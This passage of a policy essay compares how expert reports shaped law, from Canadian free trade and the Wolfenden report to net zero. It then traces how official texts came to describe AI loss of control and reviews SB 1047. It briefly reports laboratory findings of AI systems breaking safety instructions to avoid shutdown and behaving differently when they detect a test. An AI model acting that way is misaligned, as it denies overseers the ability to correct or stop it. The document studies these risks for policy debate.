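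The public was less hostile than this caution implies. In early 1984, 78 per cent of Canadians agreed that there should be free trade with the United States, according to the pollsters Adams and Parkin (2024). Mulroney may still have been right about the danger, because it is easier to favour a general idea than a treaty with terms. But the poll shows that a policy can have broad public support well before it becomes politically acceptable.

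Brian Mulroney's Liberal predecessor, Pierre Trudeau, had appointed a royal commission on the economy in 1982. Donald Macdonald, a former Liberal finance minister known as an economic nationalist, chaired it. The commission had 13 members, cost $20 million and published 72 volumes of research. In September 1985 it recommended a free trade agreement with the United States, which Macdonald called a "leap of faith". McMillan recalls that the Canadian media reported the recommendation widely and praised it. On 26 September Mulroney told Parliament that he had asked President Reagan for trade talks. Weintraub points out in *Canada Acts on Free Trade* that even then Mulroney did not use the words "free trade".

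Mulroney seems to have valued the report mainly for who had written it. In a 2007 book, David Good quotes a senior official's memory of the meeting at which Mulroney made up his mind. Simon Reisman, who later led the negotiations, was explaining the economic advantages when Mulroney said he was having trouble following. Mulroney fetched his copy of the report, observed that one Liberal, Macdonald, supported free trade while the Liberal leader opposed it, and decided to go ahead. In a 1987 speech, reproduced in Great Canadian Speeches' *Brian Mulroney’s Vision for Canada-U.S. Free Trade* (2025), he cited the commission's members, and then a list of business organisations, as supporters of his strategy.

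But the government had begun to change course before the report came out. Mulroney and Reagan agreed in March 1985 to explore a trade pact, as the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Seeks Talks on Free Trade With U.S* (1985) reported. McMillan emphasises other causes. Bills in the US Congress to restrict imports frightened Canadian exporters. The government's consultations, which began in January 1985, found that business overwhelmingly wanted a deal. Ontario's premier, the most important provincial opponent of free trade, announced his resignation, and Alberta's premier took the lead in calling for it.

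McMillan advised Mulroney, so he has some incentive to credit the government rather than a commission that Trudeau appointed. Macdonald had also endorsed free trade publicly in November 1984, so his influence may have started ten months before the report. But economists had been recommending free trade since at least the 1960s, including those at the government's own Economic Council, and no prime minister had followed their advice. Most likely, fear of American protectionism motivated Mulroney, and Macdonald's support made the policy easier to defend politically.

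Public opinion then turned against the agreement. By October 1988, during an election campaign, 34 per cent of Canadians favoured it and 48 per cent opposed it. Gregory Inwood, a political scientist who has written a book on the commission, notes in Policy Options (2025) that Mulroney's party won 42 per cent of the vote in November. The two parties opposing free trade won 53 per cent, but they split the opposition vote and Mulroney won the most seats. Parliament then approved the agreement. Opposition to it peaked at 69 per cent in 1992 and later faded. By 2022, according to Adams and Parkin, 83 per cent of Canadians supported free trade with the United States and Mexico.

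The 1984 poll casts doubt on Inwood's argument that the commission ignored public opinion. Inwood relies on the submissions the commission received, the overwhelming majority of which favoured a more nationalist policy. But unions, churches and campaign groups wrote many of them, and people who write to an inquiry are rarely typical of voters.

### Two British committees

In August 1954 the British government asked a committee under John Wolfenden to review the laws on prostitution and homosexual offences. Sex between men was a crime even in private. David Maxwell Fyfe, the home secretary who set up the committee, had expected it to recommend tighter control, according to History Hit's *The Wolfenden Report*. Its 15 members included judges, doctors, MPs and clergy. In September 1957 they recommended legalising private sex between consenting men over 21, with heavier penalties for offences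 in public. They also recommended stricter control of street prostitution. One member, James Adair, objected to relaxing the law on homosexuality, according to Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*.

The Wolfenden report of 1957 proposed tougher action on prostitution and the decriminalisation of private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The government wanted the first change, and Parliament passed it in the Street Offences Act of 1959. The government rejected the second, which did not become law until 1967. The same committee made both proposals in the same report, so its prestige cannot explain the different outcomes.

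The Archbishop of Canterbury and the British Medical Association immediately backed the report's proposal for legalisation. According to Australian Queer Archives, the quality press and the Anglican, Catholic and Methodist churches also endorsed it, while the tabloids and the police commissioners opposed it, and the ministry that had commissioned the inquiry suggested shelving the idea until the public was ready. In December 1957, 17 members of the House of Lords debated the report, and more than half of them spoke in favour of legalisation. They were among the first politicians to do so, possibly because peers do not face voters.

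The report did quickly lead to a campaign. According to The National Archives, supporters founded the Homosexual Law Reform Society in May 1958 in direct response to it. The society's first public meeting, in 1960, drew over 1,000 people. UK Parliament lists private members' bills in 1960, 1962 and 1966. Leo Abse in the Commons and the Earl of Arran in the Lords sponsored the version that became the Sexual Offences Act of 1967. The act applied to England and Wales and closely followed Wolfenden's proposal.

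According to EBSCO's account, Britain liberalised several laws in the 1960s, including those on abortion and divorce, and in this climate reform "no longer seemed unthinkable". The law might well have changed without the report, but campaigners still needed a definite proposal, and for ten years they asked for what Wolfenden had recommended. The historian Jeffrey Weeks, writing for History & Policy, considers the committee's legal and moral framework immensely influential, despite the difficulty of getting it into law.

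A later committee on a similar subject had much less success. In the late 1970s a Labour government asked the philosopher Bernard Williams to lead a review of the laws on obscenity and film censorship. Under English law at the time, a publication was obscene if it tended to "deprave and corrupt" its readers, and critics had long complained that nobody knew what this meant. The Williams Committee reported in 1979 that it had found no good evidence that pornography caused sexual crime. It concluded that the law should suppress only material that could be shown to cause harm.

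The committee wanted Parliament to replace the existing laws with a single statute. Adults would be free to read and watch what they liked, with restrictions only to protect children and to keep offensive material away from people who did not want to see it. The written word would not be restricted at all. Its legislative plan was more complete than anything Terry's committee produced, but the government shelved most of it.

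Part of the explanation is that Labour had lost power to Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives a few months before the committee reported. A liberal plan for pornography had little to offer a party that had promised voters firmer moral standards. But the change of government cannot be the whole reason, since Mulroney also inherited his commission from the opposing party and adopted its main proposal within weeks. He had an economic problem that the proposal promised to solve. Thatcher's ministers faced no comparable pressure, and they could tolerate the existing obscenity law, however confused it was.

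### Net zero

In 2008 the UK passed the Climate Change Act, which committed it to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050. Only five MPs voted against the Act, according to BusinessGreen's *What Kemi Badenoch means for the UK's fragile consensus on climate change*. A net-zero target goes further, because it requires the country to add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes. Darby (2019), in *Britain, home of industrial revolution, plans ‘net-zero’ climate change*, wrote that such ambition would have "stretched credibility five years ago".

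In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published a special report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The report concluded that the world would need to cut carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by about 2050. On 15 October, a week later, the British government asked its statutory adviser, the Committee on Climate Change, when the UK should reach net zero. Ministers had probably planned the request before the report came out, because a week is very little time for a government to react.

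The committee replied on 2 May 2019 with a 277-page report that recommended a legal target of net zero by 2050. It put the cost at 1 to 2 per cent of GDP a year. *The UK becomes first major economy to set net-zero climate goal* (Evans, 2019) points out that Parliament had accepted the same share for the 80 per cent target. This made the stricter goal much easier to defend. In a letter leaked to the Financial Times, the chancellor, Philip Hammond, wrote that the target would cost more than £1 trillion, but most newspapers welcomed the target.

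The prime minister, Theresa May, at first promised only to "respond urgently", according to The Independent's *Theresa May refuses to commit to acting ‘now’*. On 12 June she accepted the 2050 date. The 2008 Act let ministers amend the target by order, so they did not need a full bill. On 24 June the Commons approved the order without a vote after a 90-minute debate. *Parliament legislates for May’s net zero greenhouse gas target* (Forster, 2019) reports that nobody voiced opposition during the debate.

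The House of Lords voted by 155 to 116 for an amendment regretting that the government had given little detail and allowed too little scrutiny. UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* (2019) shows that the same amendment supported the goal. When critics feel obliged to endorse a policy before complaining about its details, that is good evidence that the policy is acceptable.

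Protest is the main rival explanation. Greta Thunberg's school strikes and Extinction Rebellion, a movement that blocked roads in London in April 2019, both became prominent after the summer of 2018. Sinclair's *Why the government’s 2050 net zero carbon target is not fit* reports that in June 2019 the polling company YouGov found record public concern about the environment and thought that the activists' publicity had "undoubtedly" boosted it. May was also about to leave office and wanted an achievement to be remembered for. The University of Manchester's *Net zero emissions by 2050, says UK government* reports that most people had expected the IPCC report to be quickly forgotten.

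These explanations mostly complement each other. Protest can explain why May thought the moment was right, but not the target date she chose, since Extinction Rebellion wanted a much earlier one. The date came from the Committee on Climate Change, which relied on the IPCC's science. Politicians also used the IPCC's finding directly. Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019) records that Labour's 1 May motion for the Commons to declare a climate emergency opened with that finding.

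The cross-party agreement did not last. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, and Reform UK, a populist party to the right of the Conservatives, has promised to "ditch net-zero", according to Carbon Brief. In June 2026 the Commons voted 329 to 93 on the next five-year limit on emissions, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). This was a different measure from the one in 2019, so the two occasions are not strictly comparable. Still, the leader of the opposition could now safely campaign against a position that no MP would attack in 2019.

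### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that someone could build such an organism within 10 to 30 years. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it would have few natural predators. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards the technology, members of the group wrote in Think Global Health. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already stopped her research on mirror cells, according to ZME Science.

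Before the warning, hardly any politicians had heard of mirror bacteria, so a ban on them was a policy they had never considered rather than one they found unacceptable. The group that issued the warning had no government mandate. Newspapers covered the warning, and scientists held follow-up conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

ECOticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work towards mirror organisms. In October 2025 Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments and leaving regulation of the key technologies for later. BBC Science Focus reports that by March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board was also warning that the ability to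 develop mirror life was growing.

That is a quick response to a danger at least a decade away. It has come from scientists, funders and advisory bodies, and so far it has produced voluntary restraint, not law. The restraint has required almost no sacrifice, because the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. No company sells mirror bacteria and no voter would lose a job over a ban, so the case is a limited guide to frontier AI, which companies already sell. It does show that experts can put a purely future danger on the agenda of scientific institutions without an accident, particularly when the experts giving the warning are giving up their own work.

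### Five conditions

The cases suggest that a report is more likely to change policy when experts agree, they make a specific proposal, someone in power will sponsor it, the opposition is weak or divided, and there is enough time. The table lists the two halves of the Wolfenden Report separately.

| Case | Experts agreed | Specific proposal | Government sponsor at the time | Weak or divided opposition | Outcome |
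|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes | No | Partly | No | First law after one year, weak |
| Free trade | Economists, mostly | Yes | Yes | Divided | Agreement approved after three years |
| Wolfenden, prostitution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law after two years |
| Wolfenden, homosexuality | All but one member | Yes | No | No | Law after ten years |
| Williams | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly shelved |
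| Net zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law after eight months |
| Mirror bacteria | Largely | In part | Not yet | Yes | Voluntary restraint |

**Expert agreement** hardly distinguishes the successes from the failures, because the experts agreed in nearly every case. The Williams Committee is the clearest evidence that agreement is not enough. The two inquiries into the September 2001 attacks suggest that agreement may still be necessary, but these cases cannot test that because none involved a badly split panel.

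The evidence that a specific proposal helps a report change policy is only slightly stronger. Congress acted on smoking the year after Terry's committee reported, even though the committee had recommended no remedy. Williams drew up a whole statute, and it had no effect. A clear proposal seems to affect what a government does more than whether it acts at all. Congress had to devise its own response and chose a weak one, while May could take her date from her advisers.

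The presence of a willing sponsor best fits the pattern of which proposals became law. Every proposal that the government of the day wanted became law within about three years, while the others were delayed or failed. But people often judge whether a government was willing by whether it adopted the proposal. The prostitution half of Wolfenden mostly avoids this problem, because Maxwell Fyfe had wanted tighter control before the committee met. Free trade is a harder case, because Mulroney opposed it in 1983. Events and the commission turned him into a sponsor, so a report can sometimes help create a willing sponsor. The 1967 Act counts against any strict version of the rule because backbenchers sponsored it, though they needed the Labour government to give them parliamentary time.

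Two cases suggest that policy can change even when opposition is strong. Congress required warnings on cigarettes although the manufacturers were rich and organised. Canada adopted free trade although most voters backed parties that opposed it, because those voters split their votes between the parties. Weak opposition is not enough to change policy either. Action on mirror bacteria faces little opposition, but governments have not changed policy, though they may simply see no hurry. Strong opposition may be more likely to weaken a law than to prevent it.

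**Time** is the least reliable of the five. Policy can follow a report quickly, since Mulroney took three weeks to ask for talks and the net-zero target took eight months. But Canadian economists had already argued for free trade for more than twenty years, and the 2008 Act had already given Britain a climate target, an expert committee and a quick way to change the target. Waiting did not help get the Williams Committee's statute passed. It helped in Wolfenden's case because campaigners spent the ten years bringing bills to Parliament.

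None of the five cases began with a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Smokers died of lung cancer one at a time, and mirror bacteria have not killed anyone. Canada had been through a deep recession in 1981 and 1982, but recessions are neither rare nor confined to one place. So a report can change policy without a disaster, and Birkland never claimed otherwise. Tama's finding that commissions succeed more often after a crisis is also compatible with these cases.

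Baumgartner and Jones's pattern of long stability followed by sudden change fits better, at least in Canada, where a century of caution about free trade with the United States ended within a year. The smoking polls look more like a gradual rise with one sudden jump, but they measure belief, and the theory is about policy. Whether the law on homosexuality fits depends on what one counts. The statute did not change until 1967, and then changed all at once, but debates and bills had been building for ten years. The pattern is too flexible to test on a handful of cases.

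Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later used a stricter method, examining yearly changes across all categories of the US federal budget. They found many more tiny changes, more huge ones and fewer medium-sized ones than a bell curve would produce. This supports the theory but does not show that reports cause the large changes.

These cases are a poorer guide to how often reports succeed than the larger samples of American commissions, because people remember the successful reports. Policy Options introduces the Macdonald Commission as an exception and says that the findings of royal commissions often go unused. Even the famous reports seem more successful than they were, because people also forget the recommendations that governments did not adopt. The Macdonald Commission, for example, proposed a guaranteed annual income and a reformed Senate, and Canada adopted neither.

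## How existential risk entered official language

Before a government can legislate on a danger, somebody has to describe it in an official document. In 2016, White House officials mentioned that AI might one day end humanity, but advised that the idea should have little effect on policy. Ten years later, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly told governments that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Changes in official language are easier to date than most shifts in the Overton window because the texts are public.

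### A scale for official documents

Officials who write about AI can treat existential risk in five ways:

- The risk is absent if they list AI's dangers and leave this one out.
- They dismiss it if they bring it up only to call it exaggerated or fictional.
- They treat it as speculative if they accept that it may be real one day but see no reason to act on it yet.
- They monitor it if they name it as something that governments should study or watch.
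- They act on it if they use it to justify a legal power, such as taking a model off the market.

The code depends on what the issuing body states as its own view, so a witness's opinion that a committee prints does not count. "Loss of control" and "catastrophic" harm count because officials often use these terms where scientists write "extinction". But officials don't always mean the same thing by these terms, so one of the texts needs two codes.

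Eight texts from a ten-year period show most of the scale. The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. House of Lords committees reported on AI in April 2018 and on large language models in February 2024. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. That November, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England.

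The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and had full discretion over its content. The most recent text is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts from countries including the United States, China and Russia.

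| Text | Wording | Code |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | "longer-term speculative risks" | Speculative |
| House of Lords, 2018 | AI in popular culture is "light-years away" from reality | Dismissed |
| Von der Leyen, 2023 | "risk of extinction from AI" | Monitored |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Monitored |
| House of Lords, 2024 | Fears for human existence are exaggerated; catastrophe is unlikely but possible | Extinction dismissed, catastrophe monitored |
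| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | "hypothetical future scenarios" of lost control | Monitored |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Today's systems cannot escape control, but the relevant abilities are improving | Monitored |
| United Nations, 2026 | "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Monitored |

Some of these codes are debatable. Obama's officials described a future in which humans might be "extinct at worst", then wrote that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, which were to address AI's existing safety and security problems and fund research on the rest. Because they gave a reason instead of ridiculing the idea, "speculative" fits better than "dismissed", though the practical effect was much the same as dismissal. The peers of 2018 were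 mainly complaining about Hollywood and the newspapers, so there is little evidence for their code.

Von der Leyen used the strongest words of the eight. She repeated the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety had published less than four months earlier (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). She also proposed monitoring by an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an academic article, summarises the 2024 Lords report as finding that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee also thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably and there were no good early-warning signs. A researcher who searched the report only for "existential" would therefore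 conclude that the peers had dismissed the danger, although a search for "catastrophic" would lead to the opposite conclusion.

The big change in the table falls between 2018 and 2023. In September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the British government's National AI Strategy said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. So the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 did not introduce the subject to British officials. Few people had read the strategy paper, and the 2023 statements more likely led heads of government to raise the subject in their speeches.

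These eight texts are famous rather than representative, and most come from different bodies, so the table cannot show how quickly a typical government changed its mind. The House of Lords comes closest to a fair comparison because it reported twice. Its view shifted modestly, since in 2024 the peers still thought fears of extinction were exaggerated.

### From a declaration into law

None of the eight texts could be coded "acted on", because none of them is a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does qualify for that code. The signatories at Bletchley had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the Act's preamble uses the same words in a passage on the systemic risks that the most capable general-purpose models could pose. The Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and fine the company if it refuses.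 European negotiators reached political agreement on the Act about a month after the summit, so they almost certainly took the phrase from the declaration.

A non-binding declaration can therefore supply the language for a binding law. But the phrase is one item in a long list that also covers chemical weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, and the Commission would probably have the same powers without the phrase.

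Governments can also reverse or reject measures against these risks. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, and he named among the dangers that a model could evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of very large models. Bareis and colleagues quote the bill's aim of reducing catastrophic harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

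### Why officials avoid the word "extinction"

Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the report of the UN panel he co-chairs does not appear to use "extinction" or "existential" in its main text. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech the week before the Bletchley summit, yet the declaration his government negotiated there does not contain the word "extinction". Sunak chose the wording of his speech himself, whereas 27 other countries and the EU had to agree to the wording of the declaration.

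The members of the UN panel describe their text as a broad consensus, and none of them has to endorse every point. Their mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Such a group will find it easier to drop a word that several members dislike than to argue for keeping it. The central warning on the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities, which members can accept whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

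The milder terms are also easier to support with evidence. Researchers can divide loss of control into testable behaviours, such as whether a model disobeys instructions in order to avoid being shut down, or changes its behaviour when it recognises that it is in a test. The UN panel cites laboratory results on both. No experiment can show that AI will cause extinction. Bareis and colleagues note that risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and they argue that scenarios of runaway AI can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Officials who have to defend each sentence to a minister will tend to choose claims backed by laboratory results.

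Governments also already have departments that plan for catastrophes such as pandemics and attacks on the electricity grid, and one of these can take on a catastrophic AI risk. No department is obviously responsible for extinction, and the word sounds like science fiction. Officials may be as wary of it as the think tanks that the head of CeSIA described.

The milder wording has been very useful. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other governments, and it is hard to imagine them all agreeing on a text about extinction in the time available. Regulators can also ask a company to demonstrate "control". The UN panel wants human oversight to become a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when people can intervene and whether they can reverse what an AI system has done.

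One drawback is that the wording can cover almost anything. The United Nations panel's first example of what "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is novices misusing AI, in fields ranging from biotechnology to fraud. The panel also warns of losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could mean a program that deletes a company's files or a system that nobody on Earth can stop. A minister can endorse this warning without saying which of these she is worried about.

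Wording can also affect the choice of remedy. Liability and incident reporting, two of the panel's suggestions for AI agents, mostly work after something has gone wrong, and they depend on survivors who can sue and learn from the disaster. If the danger is extinction, only prevention helps, and the case for licensing or prohibiting some systems becomes much stronger. The panel comes close to saying this when it warns that mistakes with AI are not always reversible and that society should not build systems with a potential for catastrophic harm, but it never specifies how large a catastrophe it means.

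News coverage may drop the careful wording of an official report. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that scientists had found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Its opening paragraph omitted the laboratory setting and broadened a claim about agents violating instructions into one about human control of AI in general. Readers may therefore get a warning close to the one the officials had avoided writing.

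### Two objections to talk of extinction

Many researchers think that officials should not have taken up the subject. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm, and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already worried that stories about superintelligence drew attention away from more pressing issues. One observed that such stories are easy to tell because popular books have supplied vivid thought experiments, which does not mean that they describe the greatest risk.

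The argument is that regulators have limited staff, so time spent on hypothetical systems is taken from work on police use of facial recognition or the market power of a few companies. The article on the Global Digital Compact also criticizes whose fears count. It argues that rich countries' concern with existential risk amounts to "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites Kenya, where misinformation was doing damage before large language models existed.

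Bareis and colleagues add that the academic case for existential risk is often poor. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers mainly about the subject. Many compared AI with humans as if they were rivals, and a considerable share defined dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness, which nobody can observe from outside. Few considered who would own the computers and infrastructure that a runaway system would need. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to study these conditions now, because any future loss of control would have to arise from them.

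That recommendation is sensible even for somebody who fears extinction. The review is weaker as a judgment of the risk itself, because much of the technical research on AI safety appears at conferences and in preprints, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that work without peer review dominates this debate. Finding 81 journal papers mediocre doesn't rule out a few strong arguments elsewhere. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price also disputes *Nature*'s contrast between hypothetical and actual risks. Price argues that the larger the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves attention. Governments treat nuclear accidents this way, but the principle doesn't help decide whether a particular scenario is likely enough to deserve attention.

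The other objection concerns motives. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953 the cigarette companies decided to respond to unwelcome science by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by claiming that their products could wipe out civilisation. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them.

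Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, when the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and none of them paused. In her September speech, von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they plotted together.

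Kayser-Bril argues that the companies changed the subject, and says as evidence that US government documents from 2016 never mention societal collapse among AI's risks. He is wrong about the White House report of that year, which considered human extinction and set it aside. His account of the European Commission in 2021 is more plausible. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but the final Act did. So if companies talked about future risks to escape regulation, they did not prevent these additional rules, which came partly from alarm about ChatGPT itself.

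OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although the bill addressed the very catastrophes that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warned about. The companies' opposition is hard to explain if warnings of catastrophe are a way of inviting convenient rules. But it fits a milder version of Kayser-Bril's suspicion, that companies are happy to discuss extinction as long as nobody turns the discussion into law. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to bring existential risk into US policymaking, because his October 2023 manifesto listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress.

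A company's motives do not determine whether its warning is true. Cigarette makers had a financial reason to deny that smoking caused cancer, and AI companies may have one to exaggerate their products' power. In both cases, the remedy is to ask people with no financial stake in the company. The UN panel and Bengio's safety report are attempts to do that, although some members of the UN panel work in the industry.

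### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of universities in Zurich.

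Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. If the distraction objection is right, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less than the others about present harms such as biased systems.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed high. That concern had plenty of room to fall, because participants were generally much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

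This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can hold only one worry about AI at a time. It doesn't answer critics concerned about scarce resources, because a survey participant can tick "very concerned" beside every risk on the list, but a parliamentary committee chair who gives an afternoon to superintelligence has one fewer for facial recognition. Reading a few headlines also differs from years of coverage, which could change what journalists investigate and what funders fund even if readers stay worried about everything.

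The critics' best example is probably the Bletchley summit, where the British government restricted the agenda to frontier AI. Ministers from 28 countries spent time there on loss of control that they might have spent on discrimination. But they might otherwise not have met at all, since nobody had planned a summit on discrimination. The evidence from news coverage and official reports is a little more reassuring. Existential risk came near the bottom of Allaham and colleagues' count of harms in the news. The United Nations panel's report has only a few paragraphs on loss of control and is mostly about matters such as jobs, languages, elections and sexual images of children.

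A researcher could run a direct test by asking legislators' staff to divide ten hearings among a list of AI issues. Half the staff would first read an official warning about loss of control, and the other half would read something neutral. If the warning led staff to give more hearings to loss of control and fewer to discrimination or child safety, the critics would be right about legislatures even though they are wrong about the public. If the extra hearings came instead from a topic such as AI and economic growth, the warning would have increased the total share for AI risks. Comparing real committee calendars from before and after May 2023 could provide a rougher check.

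### What moves the public

Campaigners need to know what makes people act, which is different from what worries them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are a poor way to make people act. This conclusion is inconvenient for them, because they take the risk of extinction seriously and work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns on such questions.

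In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw a given message three or four times on average. A message that people chose as best and as worst equally often would score zero.

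The message about jobs did best, followed by the three messages about children, which did almost equally well. The message about existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. Their own data fit the first explanation rather badly, because the stories that most increased Google searches about AI risk were also about death, in this case of teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Any parent can picture such a death, which is not true of extinction.

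The test compared six themes with each other and had no group that saw no message, so it cannot show that warnings of extinction have no effect. One theme would have come last even if all six were persuasive. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone signed anything. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning message may therefore be less effective at getting people to sign petitions than its score suggests.

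The 2026 polls that found most Americans opposed to data centres support the part of the argument about concrete harms, since a data centre near one's home is among the most concrete effects of AI. But the pollsters asked about data centres and bills, so their figures don't show how persuasive a warning about extinction would now be compared with one about jobs.

There is some reason to think that a message about existential risk would do better now than in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public even though nuclear war is also an existential threat. Their explanation is that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities. By the same reasoning, the incidents of 2026 may have given people a first example of AI escaping control. The enormous audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation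 post also suggests that people do not just turn away from such warnings. Showing the same 18 messages to a similar sample again would test this. Until someone does, the October 2025 ranking is better evidence about mobilisation than the number of views a post gets on X.

Warnings of extinction can influence officials without influencing the public. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the extinction statement came out, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Yet official language changed most that year. Few voters can have been demanding the change, so officials were probably responding to scientists, company heads and one another. This does not fit Joseph Lehman's view that politicians mostly follow the public, at least for official language, though laws may be different because they cost somebody money.

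Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will produce laws that also reduce the larger risks. Legislators angry about chatbots and suicide might require independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help guard against a catastrophe. They concede that legislators might instead stop at age limits. Even a strong law could leave a gap, because auditors would check for what the law requires. An audit of how a chatbot talks to teenagers, for example, would not show whether the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test.

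## Three inquiries into frontier AI and what followed

Panels in California, Australia and Britain have tried to work out what governments should require of AI companies, a question that an official warning about loss of control leaves open. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed a group of experts after he vetoed a safety bill. The Australian Parliament set up a committee of its own members, and a committee of Britain's House of Commons opened an inquiry on its own initiative. By the end of November 2026, all three places had detailed proposals for compulsory rules on frontier AI, but only California had passed any of them into law.

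### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, which the state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises SB 1047's requirements in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against cyberattacks and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance against standards set by a new Board of Frontier Models.

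The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. A developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have to pay up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. Companies that rent out computing power would have to find out whether a customer meant to train a model that the bill covered.

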